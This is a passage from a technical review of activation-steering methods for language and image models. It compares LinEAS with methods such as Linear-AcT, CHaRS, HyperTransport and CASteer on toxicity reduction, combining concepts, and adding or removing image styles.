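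That further test also supports the claim that LinEAS is robust to layer choice. LinEAS reduced toxicity at all four layer placements tried on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and perplexity never exceeded 14.7. CAA made the model more toxic at one placement and made its text unusable at another.

DSAS uses a small classifier at each layer to limit the steering of harmless text. Each classifier is trained to distinguish toxic sentences from a control set of 32 neutral ones. As the model writes, the classifier gives each token a score between 0 and 1, which sets how far the token moves towards its steered value, so a token with a score of 0.1 moves a tenth of the way. This lets the user steer toxic passages harder without degrading the rest, and it helped every method in the table. Training the classifiers together with LinEAS's maps gave the lowest toxicity on Gemma2-2B, but on the two Qwen models it did no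 better than adding the classifiers afterwards. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best result came from CAA with DSAS, which involves no joint training.

The DSAS experiments also point to a possible drawback of averaging each sentence's activations, as LinEAS does. LinEAS should work best at a strength of 1, but with DSAS it worked better above 1. The team attributes this to averaging, which it says dilutes the toxic tokens. On Gemma2-2B, the averages of clearly toxic and clearly harmless tokens were 2.84 times as far apart as the averages of toxic and non-toxic sentences. A map that covers only the distance between sentences would then move the toxic tokens much too little. The ratio probably overstates the effect, since the team used the classifiers to pick out the most extreme tokens.

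### Clustered transport

Other researchers have tried to improve on Linear-AcT by changing the map. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (CHaRS), Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that toxicity takes several forms, and that one map may not suit them all equally well. They cluster the toxic and non-toxic activations separately, then use optimal transport to pair the clusters. Each toxic cluster gets its own shift, and an activation moves by a weighted mixture of these shifts, with more weight on the nearest clusters.

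Abdullaev and colleagues compare CHaRS with Linear-AcT and do not test LinEAS. On RTP, CHaRS reduced toxicity from Linear-AcT's 0.67% to 0.53% on Gemma2-2B, from 1.93% to 1.23% on Llama3-8B and from 1.80% to 1.03% on Qwen2.5-7B. Their figures also show slightly worse general ability than with Linear-AcT on all three models, although they report no loss. On Gemma2-2B, for instance, perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 14.62 to 15.06 and MMLU accuracy fell from 51.77% to 50.69%. Some of the reduction in toxicity may therefore come from stronger steering.

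In October 2026, Makarov raised a more basic doubt in a re-test, *One Vector or Many?* (2026), by proving that the cluster shifts, weighted by cluster size, always average out to the difference between the two overall means, however the method pairs the clusters. Suppose 75% of toxic activations sit at 0 and 25% at 4, and CHaRS sends them to 1 and 9. The shifts are 1 and 5, and their weighted average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. The overall means are 1 and 3, so a plain mean shift is also 2. CHaRS can differ from a plain mean shift only for activations whose cluster weights differ from 75% and 25%.

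With the default settings in the CHaRS code, the weights for a typical token differ from the cluster sizes by only about 2 percentage points, which in this example would change the shift from 2 to about 2.1. Makarov then compared the CHaRS code with a plain mean shift at every layer, on Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. The two methods were equivalent in all eight tests, to within 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. The reported advantage of CHaRS over Linear-AcT on Gemma-2-2B did not appear either. Makarov did not test Llama3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, where Abdullaev and colleagues report larger gains.

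Clusters can help with other settings. Makarov built a version with 32 clusters that sends each token mainly to its nearest ones. Under strong steering, it left 37–39% less toxicity than a mean shift on Gemma-2-2B and 51–61% less on Granite-3.1-2B. But a nearly constant shift built from the same clusters also left about 30% less on both models, so much of the gain may come from finding a better single direction. Makarov did not test LinEAS, and the LinEAS papers do not include a mean shift with a tuned strength. Both Makarov's results and the DSAS comparison suggest that such a shift is a strong baseline.

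## Combining concepts and controlling images: from the preprint to 2026

Reducing toxicity takes one set of maps, but someone writing stories or making pictures may want several effects at once. Training new maps for every combination would soon become impractical, so the March preprint tests whether separately trained maps still work when a user applies them together.

### Two maps at once

Rodríguez and colleagues chose five concepts: day, night, elephant, football and fishing. They had Gemma2-27B write 50 sentences about each one, plus 50 about generic situations as a shared source set. They trained maps for the smaller Gemma2-2B on these sentences, using both LinEAS and Linear-AcT. The steered model then wrote 200 continuations of "Once upon a time" for each test, and Qwen-7B-Instruct judged which concepts appeared in them.

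To combine two concepts, the team applied one map and then the other at every layer. The order matters. Suppose one map doubles an activation and adds 1, while the other halves it and adds 3. An activation of 2 becomes 5 and then 5.5, but in the opposite order it becomes 4 and then 9. The team tested both orders.

| Method | One map: its concept appears | Two maps: a given concept appears | Two maps: both concepts appear |
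|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-AcT | 82% | 17% | 1.3% |
| LinEAS | 73% | 52% | 19% |
| Prompting | not tested | 39% | 17% |

Linear-AcT is better than LinEAS at single concepts but almost always fails to combine two. When it was used to combine fishing and elephant, the judge found both concepts in only 2 of 200 stories, and neither story is readable. One contains the words "as it was the bull as it snorted in the water". With LinEAS, the judge found both concepts in 25 stories, including one about a man who is fishing when a thirsty baby elephant walks up to him.

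Even so, about four in five LinEAS stories lack at least one of the two concepts. One of the ten possible pairs, day and night, is hard to fit into a short passage, but that explains only a little of the shortfall. The judge was also fairly lenient, accepting a story set on "the first night of the 2013-14 season" as being about night.

The lead over prompting is only two points. The prompt only told the model to include both concepts, and Gemma2-2B seems to be the version without instruction tuning. A model trained to follow instructions might well do better with the same prompt.

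If each concept appeared independently in 52% of stories, both would appear together in about 27%. The actual figure of 19% suggests that one concept often crowds out the other. (The preprint sometimes describes the 52% as the share of stories with at least one of the concepts. If that is what the team measured, this comparison does not hold.)

### Does sparsity help?

Rodríguez and colleagues expected sparse maps to combine better because these leave more of the model unchanged. If two maps each change a random 10% of neurons, only 1% of neurons receive both changes. Adding the sparse group lasso penalty raised the share of stories with both concepts from 16% to 19%.

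That gain is small next to the jump from Linear-AcT's 1.3% to the 16% that LinEAS achieved without any penalty, so most of LinEAS's advantage must come from something other than the penalty. One possible reason is that LinEAS steers more gently. It induced single concepts less often than Linear-AcT, and a gentler first map may leave the activations in a range that the second map can handle.

When the team set the penalty to favor dropping whole layers, the maps for all five concepts concentrated on the same few positions. Among the normalization layers that follow the feed-forward blocks, maps that changed few neurons per layer favored positions 14 to 16, while maps that changed most neurons in a layer favored positions 5, 8 and 9. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that this concentration helps maps combine, but it is hard to see why, since two maps that share layers are more likely to change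 the same neurons. If two maps each change 10% of all neurons, picked at random, about 10% of each map's neurons are also changed by the other. If both maps are confined to the same half of the layers, that overlap doubles to 20%.

Rodríguez and colleagues also compared the maps themselves. They took 83 word pairs from the MEN dataset, which has human similarity ratings for 3,000 pairs, and trained a LinEAS map on Gemma2-2B for each of the 94 words in them. Words that people rated as similar tended to get similar scales and shifts, and a suitable amount of sparsity strengthened the correlation. This suggests that the maps reflect the concept as well as quirks of the training sentences. But similar words appear in similar sentences, so other steering methods might show the same pattern.

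### Combining vectors in later work

In July 2026, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown tested combinations more thoroughly in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct towards writing traits such as rhyme, formal tone and emojis. Their vectors add a constant to the activations, as CAA does. They tuned the layer and strength of each vector separately before combining any.

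Two vectors always produced their traits less well together than alone. The average drop was 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and how the vectors were combined. Applying the two vectors at different layers left coherence at 41 out of 100 on Qwen and 48 on Llama, well below the 75 that Subbiah and colleagues require. Removing the part of one vector that pointed in the same direction as the other gave coherence scores of 37 on Qwen and 56 on Llama.

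The best compromise was to scale the vectors to equal length, average them and apply the result at layer 20. This kept the text coherent on both models, but trait scores still fell by 20 to 23 points. With four vectors, most methods produced summaries and emails that showed no sign of the requested traits.

Subbiah and colleagues did not test LinEAS, and their scores are not comparable with the preprint's percentages. Still, LinEAS fits the same pattern, as the percentage for each concept falls from 73% to about 52% when a second map is added. Rodríguez and colleagues report combinations only at full strength, but Subbiah and colleagues' results suggest that turning both maps down might produce more readable stories with both concepts.

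Research on personality traits gives another reason to doubt that overlap is the main obstacle. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports that removing the geometric overlap between trait vectors hardly changed the model's behaviour. It also found nearly independent vectors for the Big Five personality traits, whereas Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, found substantial dependence between them in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-8B.

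### Adding styles to images

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. DMD2, the image model in the LinEAS experiments, does this in a single step. It is distilled from the multi-step model SDXL, meaning that its developers trained it to reproduce SDXL's results. Training LinEAS on a single-step model takes less compute, because backpropagation passes through the model only once and each layer has only one set of activations to match.

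For the preprint, Rodríguez and colleagues trained maps for five styles: anime, art nouveau, cyberpunk, sketch and watercolor. They used 32 ordinary image captions as the source set and 32 captions with style words added as the target set. Anyone repeating the image experiments will have to choose among three reported learning rates: 0.0005 in the preprint, 0.0001 in Maiorca's thesis and 0.00001 in Rodríguez and colleagues' notes to their code.

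Two scores measure the results by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise images or text so that similar content gets similar lists. CLIPScore compares the steered image with a description of the style, and IMGScore compares it with the unsteered image for the same prompt. LinEAS reached a CLIPScore of 0.30, against 0.29 for Linear-AcT, and the two had similar IMGScores.

People saw a much larger difference. Ten participants compared images from three methods and chose the one that best blended the prompt and the style while staying faithful to the unsteered image. Across 1,000 choices, they preferred LinEAS 63.3% of the time, Linear-AcT 24.4% and ITI-C 12.4%.

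The two results conflict less than they appear to. CLIPScores span a narrow range. In a later test on DMD2, unsteered images scored about 0.20 for the target concept and the strongest method scored 0.32, so a gap of 0.01 is about a twelfth of that range. CLIPScore is also a weak measure of image quality, and Rodríguez and colleagues describe some of Linear-AcT's images as blurry and shapeless, with similar colors within each style. A choice between images also does not show how much better the preferred image is, so a small but consistent advantage can produce a large majority. The study is good evidence that these ten people preferred LinEAS, but weak evidence of how large the improvement was.

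### Removing concepts from images

The October version switches to removing concepts, which is closer to the toxicity task. Maiorca reports results for 15 concepts on DMD2: five styles such as low-poly, five objects such as a car or an hourglass, and five visual effects such as fisheye. The prompts contain the concept, and a lower CLIPScore means less of it remains.

At full strength, the three methods removed the concepts about equally well, with CLIPScores of 0.18 for LinEAS and Linear-AcT and 0.19 for ITI-C. But LinEAS preserved more of the original picture, with an IMGScore of 0.66, compared with 0.45 for Linear-AcT and 0.24 for ITI-C. These differences are stronger evidence for LinEAS than the 0.01 gap in the preprint. ITI-C may be at a disadvantage, though, because the team had chosen half strength for it in the toxicity tests.

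Maiorca presents the user study alongside these removal results, with the same percentages as in the preprint. The study almost certainly belongs to the earlier experiment on adding styles. Its description still mentions five concepts instead of 15, and participants chose the image that best blended the prompt and the style, which would be an odd question about removal. The study should not count as evidence that people prefer LinEAS for removing concepts.

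Maiorca also compares six sets of layers in DMD2. Steering all 256 normalization layers removed the most of the concept, with a CLIPScore of 0.131 and an IMGScore of 0.714. Steering the 70 feed-forward layers gave 0.137 and 0.780, and steering the attention mechanism's query and key projections gave 0.157 and 0.935. Maiorca calls this robustness, but the choices that changed the image least also removed less of the concept. The figures for all normalization layers differ from the main results for the same layers (0.18 and 0.66), so something else in the set-up must have changed.

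A more surprising result came from running the maps backwards. The inverse of a LinEAS map is

T⁻¹(x) = (x − β)/ω,

provided that ω is not zero. The inverse of 2z + 1, for example, turns 5 back into 2. When the team inverted maps that removed a concept, DMD2 tended to add the concept instead.

This is expected in a single layer, because a map that carries "car" activations to neutral values should carry neutral values back to "car" when inverted. It is not guaranteed across many layers, because the frozen layers between the maps still run forwards. Maiorca speculates that the activations have a strong underlying structure. The evidence is example images without scores, so it is unclear how often inversion works. If it is reliable, anyone who receives a map for suppressing unwanted images could use it to produce them.

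### HyperTransport: predicting the maps

LinEAS needs several minutes of training for each new concept, which is too slow if users can ask for any style. *HyperTransport* (Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) trains a second, much smaller network to predict the maps. This network takes the embedding of a concept's description and outputs a scale and a shift for every steered neuron. Its training loss compares sorted activations neuron by neuron, as in LinEAS, but does not square the distances.

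The team, which includes Suau and Rodríguez, trained the network on 610 visual concepts and tested it on 167 others. Training took about 64 GPU-hours, compared with a total of about 170 for fitting LinEAS to the 610 concepts one at a time. Once trained, HyperTransport produced the maps for a new concept on DMD2 in 0.26 seconds, while LinEAS took 936 seconds.

The table shows the CLIPScores for the original prompt, then for the added concept. The second model, Nitro-1-PixArt, also generates images in one step. LinEAS and Linear-AcT had to be trained on each test concept, whereas HyperTransport was not trained on any of them.

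| Method | DMD2 | Nitro-1-PixArt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.467 / 0.204 | 0.440 / 0.213 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.355 / 0.322 | 0.391 / 0.265 |
| LinEAS | 0.431 / 0.278 | 0.398 / 0.264 |
| HyperTransport | 0.416 / 0.280 | 0.390 / 0.266 |
| Prompting | 0.446 / 0.262 | 0.416 / 0.261 |

HyperTransport comes close to LinEAS on both models. On DMD2, Linear-AcT added concepts much more strongly than LinEAS but kept less of the prompt. In the preprint, LinEAS had a small lead in adding concepts. On Nitro-1-PixArt, the table shows little difference between Linear-AcT and LinEAS.

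Linear-AcT might be steering too hard at full strength. If its concept and prompt scores changed linearly as the user lowered its strength, it would match LinEAS's concept score at a prompt score of about 0.40, still below LinEAS's 0.431. This rough estimate suggests that LinEAS offers the better trade-off on DMD2, but the scores may not change linearly.

LinEAS also needs a minimum amount of data. With one example sentence instead of 32, its prompt score on DMD2 fell from 0.431 to 0.328, below Linear-AcT's 0.358. Maiorca and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. HyperTransport kept a prompt score of 0.441 with one sentence, though its concept score fell to 0.251.

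Prompting remains competitive with HyperTransport. In a study with 19 people, participants judged 54.7% of prompted images faithful to the original prompt, compared with 41.8% for HyperTransport. When they compared pairs of images for how well each showed the concept, they chose HyperTransport's image in 95 of the 135 comparisons where they picked only one, but in another 150 they chose both or neither. HyperTransport therefore tends to show the concept more clearly but follow the original prompt less closely. It can also take a reference image instead of a description, because its embeddings cover both text and images. On DMD2, reference images worked about as well as text.

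### CASteer and multi-step models

Maiorca and colleagues acknowledge two limits that HyperTransport shares with LinEAS. The same map applies to every part of the image, which suits an overall style better than a change to one object. The method also has one map per layer for a single pass through the model. In multi-step diffusion, the activations change as the noise is removed, so a map that is right for a nearly finished picture may be wrong for one that is still mostly noise. The results on DMD2 and Nitro-1-PixArt therefore do not establish how well LinEAS would work on multi-step models.

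Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) address both limits without training in *CASteer*. They generate images from pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a picture of a man" with and without "baroque style". During generation, they record the outputs of the cross-attention layers, where information from the prompt enters the image. The steering vector s is the average difference between the two sets of outputs, scaled to length 1. They compute a separate vector for each layer and denoising step.

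To remove the concept, CASteer measures how much of it is present in each patch of the image. If c is the layer's output for a patch, the new output is

c − β max(s·c, 0) s,

where s·c is the length of c along the concept's direction and β sets the strength (it is unrelated to the shift β in LinEAS). Suppose that s is (1, 0) and β is 1. A patch with output (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), losing everything along the concept's direction. A patch with output (−1, 2) stays as it is, because it contains none of the concept. In one example with the cartoon dog Snoopy, s·c was high in the patches that showed Snoopy and low throughout images of Pikachu or an ordinary dog.

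This selectivity resembles that of Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering, but CASteer needs no classifier. Gaintseva and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICLR in 2026, also use the vectors to add concepts and replace objects.

CASteer requires paired prompts, though these are easy to write for images. It also needs a vector for every combination of layer and step, so a model with 70 cross-attention layers and 50 steps would need 3,500 vectors per concept. But it works on multi-step models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL as well as faster distilled ones. The LinEAS experiments use different image models and tests, so the published scores do not show which method removes concepts better.
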